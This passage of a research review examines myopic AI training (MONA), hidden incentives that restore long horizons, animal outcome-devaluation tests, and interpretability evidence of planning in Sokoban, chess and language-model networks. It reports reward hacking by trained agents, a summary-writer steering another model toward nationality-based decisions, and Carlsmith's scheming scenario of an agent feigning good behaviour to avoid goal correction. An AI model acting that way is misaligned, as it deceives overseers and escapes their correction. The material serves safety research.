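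Filan thinks the example is less damaging than it looks. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and the commentators soon began to see its point, so a strong player might have approved of it without being able to invent it. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Because Go has an undisputed score, this experiment would help show how much performance MONA sacrifices when the reward is right. The three environments cannot settle that question, since their designers deliberately made the reward wrong.

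The approval must not be based on observed results. In a variant of the loan task, a separate, fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers approved or rejected the agent's summary based on whether the copy succeeded. The agent then learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality. An overseer who consults a prediction market runs a similar risk, because traders may foresee a high reward without saying that a hack will produce it.

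MONA also does not stop single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer, and an assistant can flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. In the interview with Filan, Lindner favours the longest step within which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. On this view, an overseer might check a research agent's approach after an hour instead of judging the result after a day.

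Designers can also let the agent count reward a few steps ahead and rely on approval beyond that, but Lattimore and Hutter showed that such a sliding window can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Looking further ahead can also reduce reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second agent chooses a path that turns bad later. For similar reasons, an agent can stumble into the start of a multi-step hack, so they do not claim that a short horizon rules such hacks out. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and advise against using it for current ones, for which they consider monitoring and correction sufficient.

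*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the approval comes from a learned model instead of exact calculations. The table compares the best result from these trials with the results the original researchers released for a neural network.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
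| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent rarely did anything useful. Heath attributes the failure to insufficient training. This trial ran for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The trials do not show whether a longer run would have brought back the intended behaviour, the hack or both.

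*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) did not test myopic training, but it helps show what MONA would leave unsolved. The paper converted a set of simple grid-based safety tests into text and found that language models exploited faulty rewards without any further training. Reinforcement learning made the problem worse because the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before finding safer ones. Assigning credit more precisely to individual actions did not solve it. Shortening the horizon does not remove the incentive to use an exploit that is rewarded immediately.

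### Learners that cooperated with their future selves

Even if a designer sets γ to 0, another part of the training process may reward long-term results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
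|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. The agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if γ is 0. Each learner in the experiment was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. With γ = 0 and no other training process, the learners defected almost all the time, as intended.

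Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which ran many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. A learner that had happened to cooperate for several steps scored well because its earlier cooperation raised its later rewards, so the loop copied it. Large populations often came to cooperate, even though cooperating lowered immediate reward and each learner was still trained with γ = 0. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more likely.

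These learners could not think about the future. The outer loop that selected them had a longer horizon than the training inside it, and the resulting policies reflected that longer horizon. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a training method and keep whichever version performs best over the long run may apply a similar but weaker pressure.

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They tested Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and most of its defection followed defection, for −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, because the agent attributed the effects of its previous action to its present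 one. If it had tried each action equally often after each history, it would have estimated 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most cases, although it remained as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and an interval of one step. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made the users' interests shift faster and further.

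### Other routes back to a long horizon

A network trained to imitate people may learn to imitate their long-term plans. If it is asked to continue an ambitious executive's work, it could pursue the executive's aims for as long as it plays that role. Training might also favour goals without a deadline because they are simpler to represent. "Collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until midnight", and the two goals lead to the same behaviour if every training run ends at midnight. It is unclear how strongly training favours simpler goals.

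Short-sighted agents might also cooperate by reasoning about one another. Today's stamp collector could reason that yesterday's was almost identical to it and probably made the same choice, and so leave some stamps for tomorrow. Myopic training should discourage this, because leaving stamps behind reduces today's reward. But the Q-learning agents mechanically made a similar inference, from present cooperation to past cooperation, and in three runs training did not correct it.

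A more troubling possibility is that training favours a longer horizon in an agent with the wrong goal. If the agent is short-sighted, it pursues that goal openly, loses reward, and training changes it. An agent with the same goal and a long horizon might do what its trainers want for now, to keep them from changing the goal, and this would earn it more reward during training. Correcting the goal would also raise the reward, so the argument needs a further reason to think that correcting the goal is harder than lengthening the horizon.

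Training an agent on approval may teach it to plan ahead. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an overseer who judges actions by imagining their results rewards an agent for actions that make the overseer imagine good results. In Ngo's example, as Filan describes it, an AI system writes the opening of a book. The overseer imagines the rest and likes it, without noticing that the book will become propaganda for AI. Lindner accepts that such a strategy could earn the highest approval, but thinks an agent is unlikely to learn it in training, because its early steps would have to look better to the overseer than honest ones.

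According to Filan, the overseer most at risk is one who foresees an attractive result but not the bad way the agent will reach it. An overseer who foresees neither will not reward the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner considers this mistake unlikely for a person who thinks a plan through, though he agrees that a prediction market could make it. His view seems too optimistic for complicated plans, since people often approve of a company's forecast profits without being able to trace how it will earn them.

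### Whether capable agents can stay short-sighted

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is the unit into which engineers naturally divide training, such as one game or one conversation. The other is the period over which training rewards results. Krueger's experiments show how these can differ, since a designer who looked only at γ would have thought the rewarded period was one step.

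Carlsmith is concerned with goals that extend beyond the episode. An agent might develop such a goal before it understands that it is in training, because nothing in training gave the goal a time limit. Training might also produce one because an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to earn high reward while its trainers are watching. In both cases, the agent may behave during training exactly like one that cares only about the episode. Trainers could try to tell the two apart by offering a gain after the episode in return for a loss within it, but an agent with a long-term goal could decline if it recognised the test.

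Sceptics in the tradition of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that designers can make a highly capable agent short-sighted. They argue that thinking well about the long term is hard to separate from caring about it, because both rely on the same general skill of working out how to make things happen. They accept that an agent could think well about the long term without caring about it. But they expect that if someone searched for programs that think well about the long term, almost all of the first thousand found would also care about it.

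Proponents of short-sighted agents usually reply that an agent's reasoning ability does not determine what it wants. An agent that prefers one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute is as coherent as one that counts every future paperclip equally. A program for the field could correctly calculate that planting is worth 15 and gathering 10, and still gather because it counts only the next reward. The discount factor is part of what an agent aims at, and an agent with γ = 0 gains nothing at the present step by changing it. This answers the objection that a rational agent would adopt whatever discount factor suits its environment.

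This shows that such an agent is possible, which the sceptics had already granted. Their claim is about which agents training tends to produce, and the thousand programs are a thought experiment, not a count. They also say that nobody knows how to train a network to pursue one precisely chosen goal. That makes it doubtful that training can reliably produce short-sighted agents, but it equally undermines confident predictions about what goals a network will acquire instead. MONA avoids part of the dispute by leaving the long-term thinking to the overseer. This helps less as tasks become harder, because an agent that has to propose good ten-year plans must itself predict what will happen in ten years.

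Another question is whether short-sighted agents would be useful enough. Carlsmith thinks systems trained on fairly short episodes might do much valuable work. A long project can consist of short tasks whose results someone can judge, and a builder can lay a good foundation without caring whether the building stands in a century. In the interview with Filan, Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. He therefore expects an agent trained on expert approval to become much better at research than he is, and perhaps good enough to automate alignment research.

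This works less well where nobody can judge the intermediate steps, or where the agent must act faster than an overseer can respond. Good approval is also expensive, and Lindner thinks it probably costs more than myopic training saves in computation. Developers have a commercial reason to train on final results, which they can often check automatically. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents built for long tasks, reports that a single final reward gives less and noisier guidance per step as tasks lengthen, so supervising individual steps has become a central technical problem. Developers may therefore build much of the step-by-step feedback that MONA needs. But if they add the rewards for each step together and optimise the total, the agent has a reason to plan for later rewards.

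## Telling goal-directed action from habit by changing the outcome

The programmer of an agent can check its code to see whether it compares outcomes when it acts. With an animal or a trained network, observers often have only its behaviour as evidence, and in a world that never changes, a planner and an agent with a stored rule can behave identically. Their behaviour can differ when something changes after learning, because the planner makes a new prediction while the stored rule stays the same. Psychologists who study animal learning use this difference in a test called outcome devaluation.

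### The experiment with rats

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it. Or past rewards may have linked the lever to pressing, so that the lever triggers a press whatever the food is now worth to the rat. Psychologists call the first kind of action goal-directed and the second habitual. Drummond and Niv connect them with rival theories by the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike. If Tolman was right that rats learn what their actions bring about, a rat should press less when it no longer wants the food or when pressing no longer produces it.

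In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats' lever pressing depends on the value of the food it earns. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually produce such an aversion by making an animal ill after it eats. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

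The control group had the same kind of bad experience with a food, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food during the test also matters, because if pressing had still delivered it, the rats could have learned from the test itself that pressing led to something unpleasant, and even a purely habitual rat would then have slowed down.

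*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. However, rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food tray, which comes closer to the reward than pressing the lever, also stayed sensitive, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this less persuasive.

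### Model-based and model-free control

Daw and colleagues explain these results with two methods from reinforcement learning. A model-based agent learns where each action leads and what each outcome is worth. When it chooses, it works through the possible sequences of actions to predict their results, which is what planning means here. A model-free agent picks the action with the highest stored estimate of long-run value. In the empty field at γ = 0.9, those estimates are 15 for planting and 14.5 for gathering.

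The stored value of 15 for planting does not record that it came from harvests worth 2 each, so it does not change when the harvest loses value. When the agent next plants, a common learning rule moves the stored value part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached. Suppose the harvest falls to 1.2 and the agent has already learned, from a field that someone else planted, that a planted field is now worth only 12. The target is then −3 + 0.9 × 12 = 7.8. If the agent moves a tenth of the way each time, the stored value falls from 15 to 14.28, which is below the 14.5 for gathering. A single planting with feedback can therefore make a model-free agent look like a planner, so the test has to withhold feedback.

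Daw and colleagues propose that animals have both methods because each is more reliable in different conditions, and that the brain uses whichever is more certain about the value of an action. Early in training this favours planning, because one new observation immediately affects the predicted value of every action that leads to it. Stored values change more slowly, because the values of the states in between have to be updated first. But each further step of planning adds some error, which looking up a stored value avoids. With enough training, the stored value becomes the more reliable guide to the lever press, which is two steps from the food.

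In simulations by Daw and colleagues, this switch happened for the lever press but not for entering the tray, where the agent has one fewer step to work through. It also did not happen with two actions and two foods, because the agent then had less experience of each. The simulations match the pattern in the rats, but Daw and colleagues did not aim to reproduce the exact rates of pressing.

Studies of brain damage give some independent support. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learned the task fairly normally but stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, removed that sensitivity even after moderate training. Each kind of control therefore seems able to take over when the other is impaired. A single action can also involve both. An agent can search a few steps ahead and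 use stored values for whatever lies beyond, as a chess program does.

### Storing where actions lead

There is a method in between that stores where actions lead but not what those places are worth. Its name is the successor representation. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as the discounted number of times an agent can expect to be in each future state if it follows a given policy. In symbols,

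M(s, s̃) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 𝟙(sₜ₊₁ = s̃)], starting from s₀ = s

where 𝟙 is 1 if the agent is in state s̃ at that step and 0 otherwise, and E averages over chance. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each count by the present reward in the corresponding state and adds up the results.

Rewards in the field depend on the action as well as the state, so counting actions is easier. Suppose the agent learned its counts at γ = 0.9 while planting whenever the field was empty.

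| Action now | Gatherings | Plantings | Harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Plant | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Planting now leads to a harvest at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 harvests. Gathering now delays the planting and all the harvests by one step, which reduces that total to 8.1. If each harvest is worth 2, planting is worth −3 + 9 × 2 = 15, and gathering is worth 1 − 3 × 0.9 + 8.1 × 2 = 14.5. The model-free agent stores these same values, but the successor learner can recalculate them when the value of a harvest changes.

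It cannot do this when the consequences of its actions change. The counts combine many steps into one total, which, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, loses the information about individual steps. The method therefore suits an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its rewards vary, such as a delivery robot that works in one building but gets a new destination every day.

### What each agent would do in the field

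Three agents have all learned to plant at γ = 0.9. In one test, they learn that a harvest now yields 1.2 instead of 2. In another, they learn that the seeds no longer grow, so planting still reduces reward by 3 but leaves the field empty. Each agent then faces an empty field, without having planted since the change. The table lists the value each agent puts on planting, then on gathering.

| Agent | Harvest falls to 1.2 | Seeds stop growing |
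|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7.8 against 10: gathers | 6 against 10: gathers |
| Stored action values | 15 against 14.5: plants | 15 against 14.5: plants |
| Successor representation | 7.8 against 8.02: gathers | 15 against 14.5: plants |

Devaluing the harvest separates the agent with stored values from the other two, but it doesn't separate the planner from the successor learner. To separate those two, a tester has to change what planting leads to. A single devaluation test, even a well-controlled one, is therefore not enough to show that an agent plans.

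The successor learner makes the right choice but undervalues gathering. It values gathering at 8.02 because its counts are based on planting at the next step, as it always has. The planner includes the option to keep gathering, which gives the correct value of 10. The error never affects the choice in this field, since both agents stop planting once the harvest is worth less than about 1.44. It would matter where a better course requires two new choices in a row. Suppose a reward appears to the left of a second junction, where the agent has always turned right. Its counts at the first junction include no visits to the reward's location, so the new reward gives it no reason to head for the second junction.

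### Passing without planning, and failing with it

A stored rule can pass the devaluation test if it takes the outcome's current value as an input. Consider the policy "if the field is empty and a harvest is worth more than 1.44, plant; if it is empty otherwise, gather; if it is planted, harvest". An agent with this policy stops planting as soon as it learns that the harvest yields 1.2. It does so without predicting outcomes or comparing options when it acts, because its designer worked out the threshold beforehand. With another condition about whether seeds grow, it would pass the second test too.

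If an agent behaves differently when the outcome changes, that is evidence that its behaviour depends on the outcome, but only indirect evidence of how it computes what to do. A tester can strengthen this evidence by making many changes that nobody is likely to have prepared for, because a stored rule can cover them all only if it is very large or exploits some regularity in them.

Failing the test is ambiguous as well. A planner with γ = 0 ignores the harvest, so it gathers whether a harvest is worth 2 or 1.2. A tester who changed only the harvest would wrongly conclude that it follows a fixed habit. To change this agent's choice, the tester would have to make gathering worse than −3, so that planting became the better next step. The test can therefore reveal planning only if the altered outcome lies within the agent's horizon. An agent may also fail because it hasn't noticed the change,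 or because the task is too hard for it, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises about behavioural tests of language models.

### Whether habits are stored values

Daw and colleagues treat a habit as the use of stored values. Researchers have tested this account by comparing the devaluation test with a separate measure of planning, the two-step task. In this task, a participant chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to its own box 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's box 30 per cent of the time, and the box may contain a coin. Suppose a choice leads to the less likely box and that box contains a coin. A model-free learner tends to repeat the choice because it was rewarded, whereas a model-based learner tends to switch because the other picture is more likely to lead back to that box.

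In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play this game online for gold and silver coins. After 200 trials, they told participants that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more coins of that kind would earn nothing. Every choice cost one cent, and participants no longer saw the results of their choices. Those who had shown more model-based learning were better at giving up the worthless coins. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) had found a similar link using chocolate milk and tomato juice, but with only 18 men, some of whom they had to exclude.

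These results support the connection between planning and sensitivity to devaluation, but they give much less support to the idea that habits are stored values. In the experiment by Gillan and colleagues, the strength of a participant's model-free learning had no detectable connection with whether they kept working for worthless coins. Gillan and colleagues also note that the test is limited because persistence may come from a strong habit, weak goal-directed control or both.

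A rival theory holds that habits do not involve values, and that an action becomes more likely simply because the agent has performed it often and recently. Both theories predict that a well-practised planter will keep planting immediately after the harvest loses its value. Their predictions differ if the planter continues and sees the results. A stored value would fall with each disappointing result, whereas repetition would strengthen the habit.

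The effect of overtraining is also less certain in people than in rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long practice. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. More practice did not make them more likely to press it. Two of the other experiments repeated the only published study that had found an overtraining effect in people. That study had 31 participants in total, and the repeats had at least 24 in each group.

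The pedal experiment provides little evidence about everyday habits, because thirty-three trials are few compared with years of locking a front door. It also used two responses and two outcomes, and even overtrained rats stay sensitive to changes in the outcome under that condition. But the failures make it risky to assume that an agent has formed a habit just because it has practised an action many times.

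In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) question whether habit should be defined by indifference to the outcome. Their 41 participants played stockbrokers and learned which company traded in which currency and, separately, which button earned each currency. When a company's symbol later appeared, they tended to press the button for its currency, although they had never practised pressing it in response to the symbol. Many researchers regard such cue-driven responses as habitual, but the tendency disappeared once participants learned that the currency had become worthless. Eder and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which spoiling the taste of a lemonade removed a similar tendency when participants expected to drink it straight afterwards, but not when they expected to drink it later. On its own, the result for later drinking might look like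 habit, but a short horizon could also produce it.

### A version for language-model agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for language-model agents. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, which some theories attribute to weak goal-directed control and others to overly strong habits. In an earlier human experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as other people did, but they knew less about which response earned which outcome and more often kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless.

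The proposed experiment has four stages:

1. The experimenters make identical copies of an agent and reward each copy for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy gets brief training and the other gets long training.
2. They make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment.
3. They present the cues again without any feedback.
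4. If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, they test what it knows about the outcomes and switch off the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response.

The two explanations of persistence predict different results.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | Persists about equally after both | Persists only after long training |
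| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Switching off the link from cue to response | Still persists | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Unlike rats, language models can be copied exactly, so any difference between the copies must come from their training. But a language model's training text contains descriptions of habits, and the model may produce the expected pattern by continuing that text. Schulz and Scheuber therefore want other language models to forecast the result, and they add a copy that reads a description of the training without undergoing it. If this copy behaves like the trained one, the experiment cannot show that the training produced a habit. They put the most weight on switching off the link, because this leaves the text the agent sees unchanged.

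Telling the agent that the reward has been cut, instead of cutting it silently, can also make planning harder to detect. A model could have learned from text that people stop working for things they have just heard are worthless, and it could then pass the test in the same way as the stored rule with a threshold of 1.44. A silent change makes this less likely, but the agent has to experience the new reward to know that anything has changed.

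Schulz and Scheuber state that this experiment has not been run. The nearest result they cite is that the language model GPT-3 showed signs of model-based choice in a two-step task presented as text. That is a reason to expect some sensitivity to devaluation, but it does not show what would happen after long training with rewards. The experiment would also be hard to run in practice, because an experimenter can switch off a habit pathway only if it is separate from the rest of the network, and such parts are rarely easy to separate in current language models.

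Some designers build the separation in. The agent described by Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, has one module that retrieves habits in response to cues and another that uses a language model to predict the results of possible actions. A third module scores each action as

w × value for the goal + (1 − w) × habit strength

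and chooses the highest score. Stress and tiredness lower w. Suppose a habit has strength 0.8 but its outcome has become worthless, while the best alternative has a value of 1 and no habit behind it. At w = 0.6 the habit scores 0.32 and the alternative 0.6, so the agent stops. At w = 0.3 the scores are 0.56 and 0.3, so it carries on.

An experimenter could easily switch off this agent's habit module and confirm that the habitual action stops. But the agent's habits come from 571 pairs of cues and actions drawn from research on people, not from rewards it has received. The agent could therefore help check that the test works on a system whose parts are known, but it could not show whether training with rewards produces habits in a language model.

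## Whether trained neural networks plan ahead internally

Unlike the agent that Bao and colleagues built, most trained networks have no separate modules for habits and planning. Training gradually adjusts a network's weights, often millions of them, so that its outputs score better, and nobody specifies what the network should compute between input and output. The weights stay fixed after training, as in a stored policy, but they could still carry out a search each time the network acts, just as a chess program searches using fixed code. Searching may take less space than storing the answers, since a complete table soon becomes too large.

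In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that itself searches for options that score well by an internal standard. Training searches over weights, while the mesa-optimiser searches over actions or plans, and its standard can differ from the one used in training. Elster made a similar point about natural selection and human foresight. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann later described policies that plan towards internally represented goals. Such a policy represents outcomes it could bring about, predicts which courses of action would lead to them, and chooses a course by how it rates the outcomes.

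### Representing an outcome and comparing outcomes

Suppose a network trained on the field example has learned to plant. Researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and find some that predict the harvest while the field is still empty. This is weak evidence of planning, because planting always leads to a harvest, so any activation that accompanies planting also predicts the harvest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably predict many of its later numbers from its activations, although the task needs no planning.

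Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation of a future result by changing its activations. For example, a network that chooses between planting and gathering may have activations that represent the harvest. If erasing them stops the network from planting, the network uses them. But it could still be following a stored rule in which an empty field activates "harvest" and "harvest" activates planting. A planner would also represent the result of gathering, and its choice would depend on how the two results compare.

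### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The agent cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so an agent that walks a long way to reach the correct side of a box accepts a loss for a later gain.

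In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no model of how the board responds to moves and no search procedure. They did help it by having it run through its three layers three times before each move and by giving it a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer.

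Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. To look for such sequences, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from weighted sums of activations. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 weights, so they could do little computation themselves. They still did far better than probes that received the board itself.

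Together, the answers for all the squares map the routes the agent is going to take. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change as the network ran. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first produced a short route that could not work and then replaced it with a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. This is the study's most direct evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but it consists of selected examples.

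They then made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. Across 1,000 puzzles, the decoded routes came to predict the agent's later actions more accurately. The board did not change during the pause, so the improvement came from the extra computation. The agent began to solve more puzzles when given this extra time at about the same point in training that the probes began to find routes in its activations.

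To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own walking route and another 200 for the route of a box, and repeated it with random patterns for comparison.

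| Layer changed | Walking route | Walking route, random pattern | Box route | Box route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network uses the routes that the probes found, but these success rates do not show how it selects between routes. A network that selected its route by a fixed rule and then stored it could be redirected in the same way.

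*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that for the same type of network. The researchers could read the routes without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them carry parts of routes. A high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some of these channels predict moves more than ten steps away, up to the end of the puzzle. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

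The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Fixed weights extend each mark by a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

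In one test level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards then solved a 40 × 40 level, which it could not have done with a set of memorised answers.

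This network therefore holds several courses of action at once and drops the ones that fail. But it compares them more crudely than the Bellman equation does. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, yet the numbers along a route do not fall as the route gets longer. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network compares routes by whether and how soon they connect, not by their total reward, which makes it closer to a goal-based agent than a utility-based one in Russell and Norvig's terms.

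Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The case for an internal search is strong, and they found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately. Their claim that the channel numbers are a learned value function is weaker, given the differences they list themselves. The setting also favours planning, because the puzzle demands it and the network's design suits it unusually well. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and in a network without the repeated runs, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

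### Look-ahead in chess networks

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a neural network could play chess without a search program. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million games annotated by the chess engine Stockfish. The networks had up to 270 million parameters, and the data contained about 15 billion annotations, or about 55 for each parameter of the largest network. The resulting player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, although it did not match Stockfish perfectly.

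Planning is "amortised" when its computation has been done in advance. Here Stockfish had done it, much as the makers of an endgame table do. The rating shows that a stored policy can capture most of what a search would find, but not whether the network recognises patterns in the present position or works through future moves.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Leela Chess Zero's neural network. Leela normally combines this network with a search program, but they studied the network alone, which proposes a move after a single run through its 15 layers. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

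Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for one square into its run on the real position, and measured how much less likely it became to play the right first move. The square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, changing that square's activations lowered the odds of the right move, on average, by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Changing the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role would reduce it to about 37 per cent.

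"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes a connection that often passes information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. The connection depends on one attention weight out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight to zero reduced the network's odds of choosing the correct first move by enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A probe could predict where the third move would land from the network's internal activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when applied to an untrained copy.

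In these puzzles, Leela's choice of move depends on the move it would make after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues kept the puzzles where look-ahead seemed most necessary, which favours this result. They also say they followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the chess network Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions. A network has to represent several lines to compare them, but finding those lines inside it does not explain how it chooses among them.

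Even when Leela finds the winning line, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output was different. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described also appeared in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In the last layers, however, the network's output shifted towards safe moves.

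When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The training objective does not explain the failures, because Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its search program, and the search devoted an average of 93 per cent of its effort to the correct move in these positions. The network's look-ahead had found the sacrifice, but a general preference for safety, which presumably helps in ordinary games, outweighed it.

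Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. A program that gave the network both positions and compared the estimates would usually have chosen the sacrifice, but the network's own choice of move did not reflect this comparison.

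### Rhymes and articles in language models

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations for "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line, seven words before the model wrote it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those activations, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They could also insert an unsuitable word such as "green", and the model would end the line with it. But this evidence consists of a few examples from one model whose workings are not public.

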